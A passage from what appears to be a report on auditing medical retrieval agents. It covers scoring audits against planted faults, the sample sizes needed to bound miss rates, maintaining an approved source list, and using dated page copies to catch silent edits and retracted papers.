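If the tester records every planted fault, software can do much of the scoring. The automated test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for example, compares an auditor's verdicts with a list of corrupted claims. The score should cover the evidence as well as the answer, because checking only the answer can miss a conflict in the evidence. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, found several correct answers where the retrieved text contained a contradiction.

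Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If an agent catches all of 50 planted retractions, its true miss rate could still be about 6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Showing that the rate is below about 1% takes 300 planted retractions without a miss. The developer should also repeat the audit whenever the model, the search tool or the list changes. Chauhan (2026) warns in *Dead Science Walking* that automated evaluation can favor systems that ignore retractions if nobody scores how systems handle them.

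### Maintaining the list

A medical list needs someone with medical knowledge to choose the sources and an engineer to test how the software matches them. Having two people approve each change is safer, since a single bad entry can expose every user. Each entry should state why the source is there, which parts of the site it covers, who approved it and when the next review is due. This is a lot of work for a long list. Checking all 118 sites in WHO's vaccine network against its 34 criteria would take 4,012 judgments.

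Some events should prompt an immediate review, such as a new owner for the domain, a new comment section, or an official reversal that cites no new evidence. The maintainer can suspend the entry during the review, narrow it to the sound parts of the site, or remove it. Removal must also cover cached copies and stored answers based on the source, or the agent may keep using them. The maintainer should record the reason so that the publisher can challenge it and a successor doesn't add the site back by mistake.

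Nobody seems to have measured how quickly maintainers notice a bad entry or how many hours a list takes to maintain.

### Saved copies

Dated copies of listed pages help detect silent edits, where a publisher changes the text without saying so. Software can compare the live page with the last copy and alert the maintainer if a recommendation has changed. Copies also let someone check later what the agent read. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that retrieval systems may cite evidence that nobody can later reconstruct.

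Copies can be hard to get. Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals but succeeded with only 39. The other pages blocked the software or were unavailable.

Saved copies can also be out of date. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of research papers, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of those in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The online catalogue OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers it contained from a separate sample. An agent should therefore check a paper's status online even if it reads the text from a saved copy.

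Comparing a page with a saved copy shows whether the page has changed but not which version is right. In the CDC cases described earlier, the saved copy was better for autism but not for the vaccine schedule. A person with medical knowledge should review changes like these before the agent uses either version.
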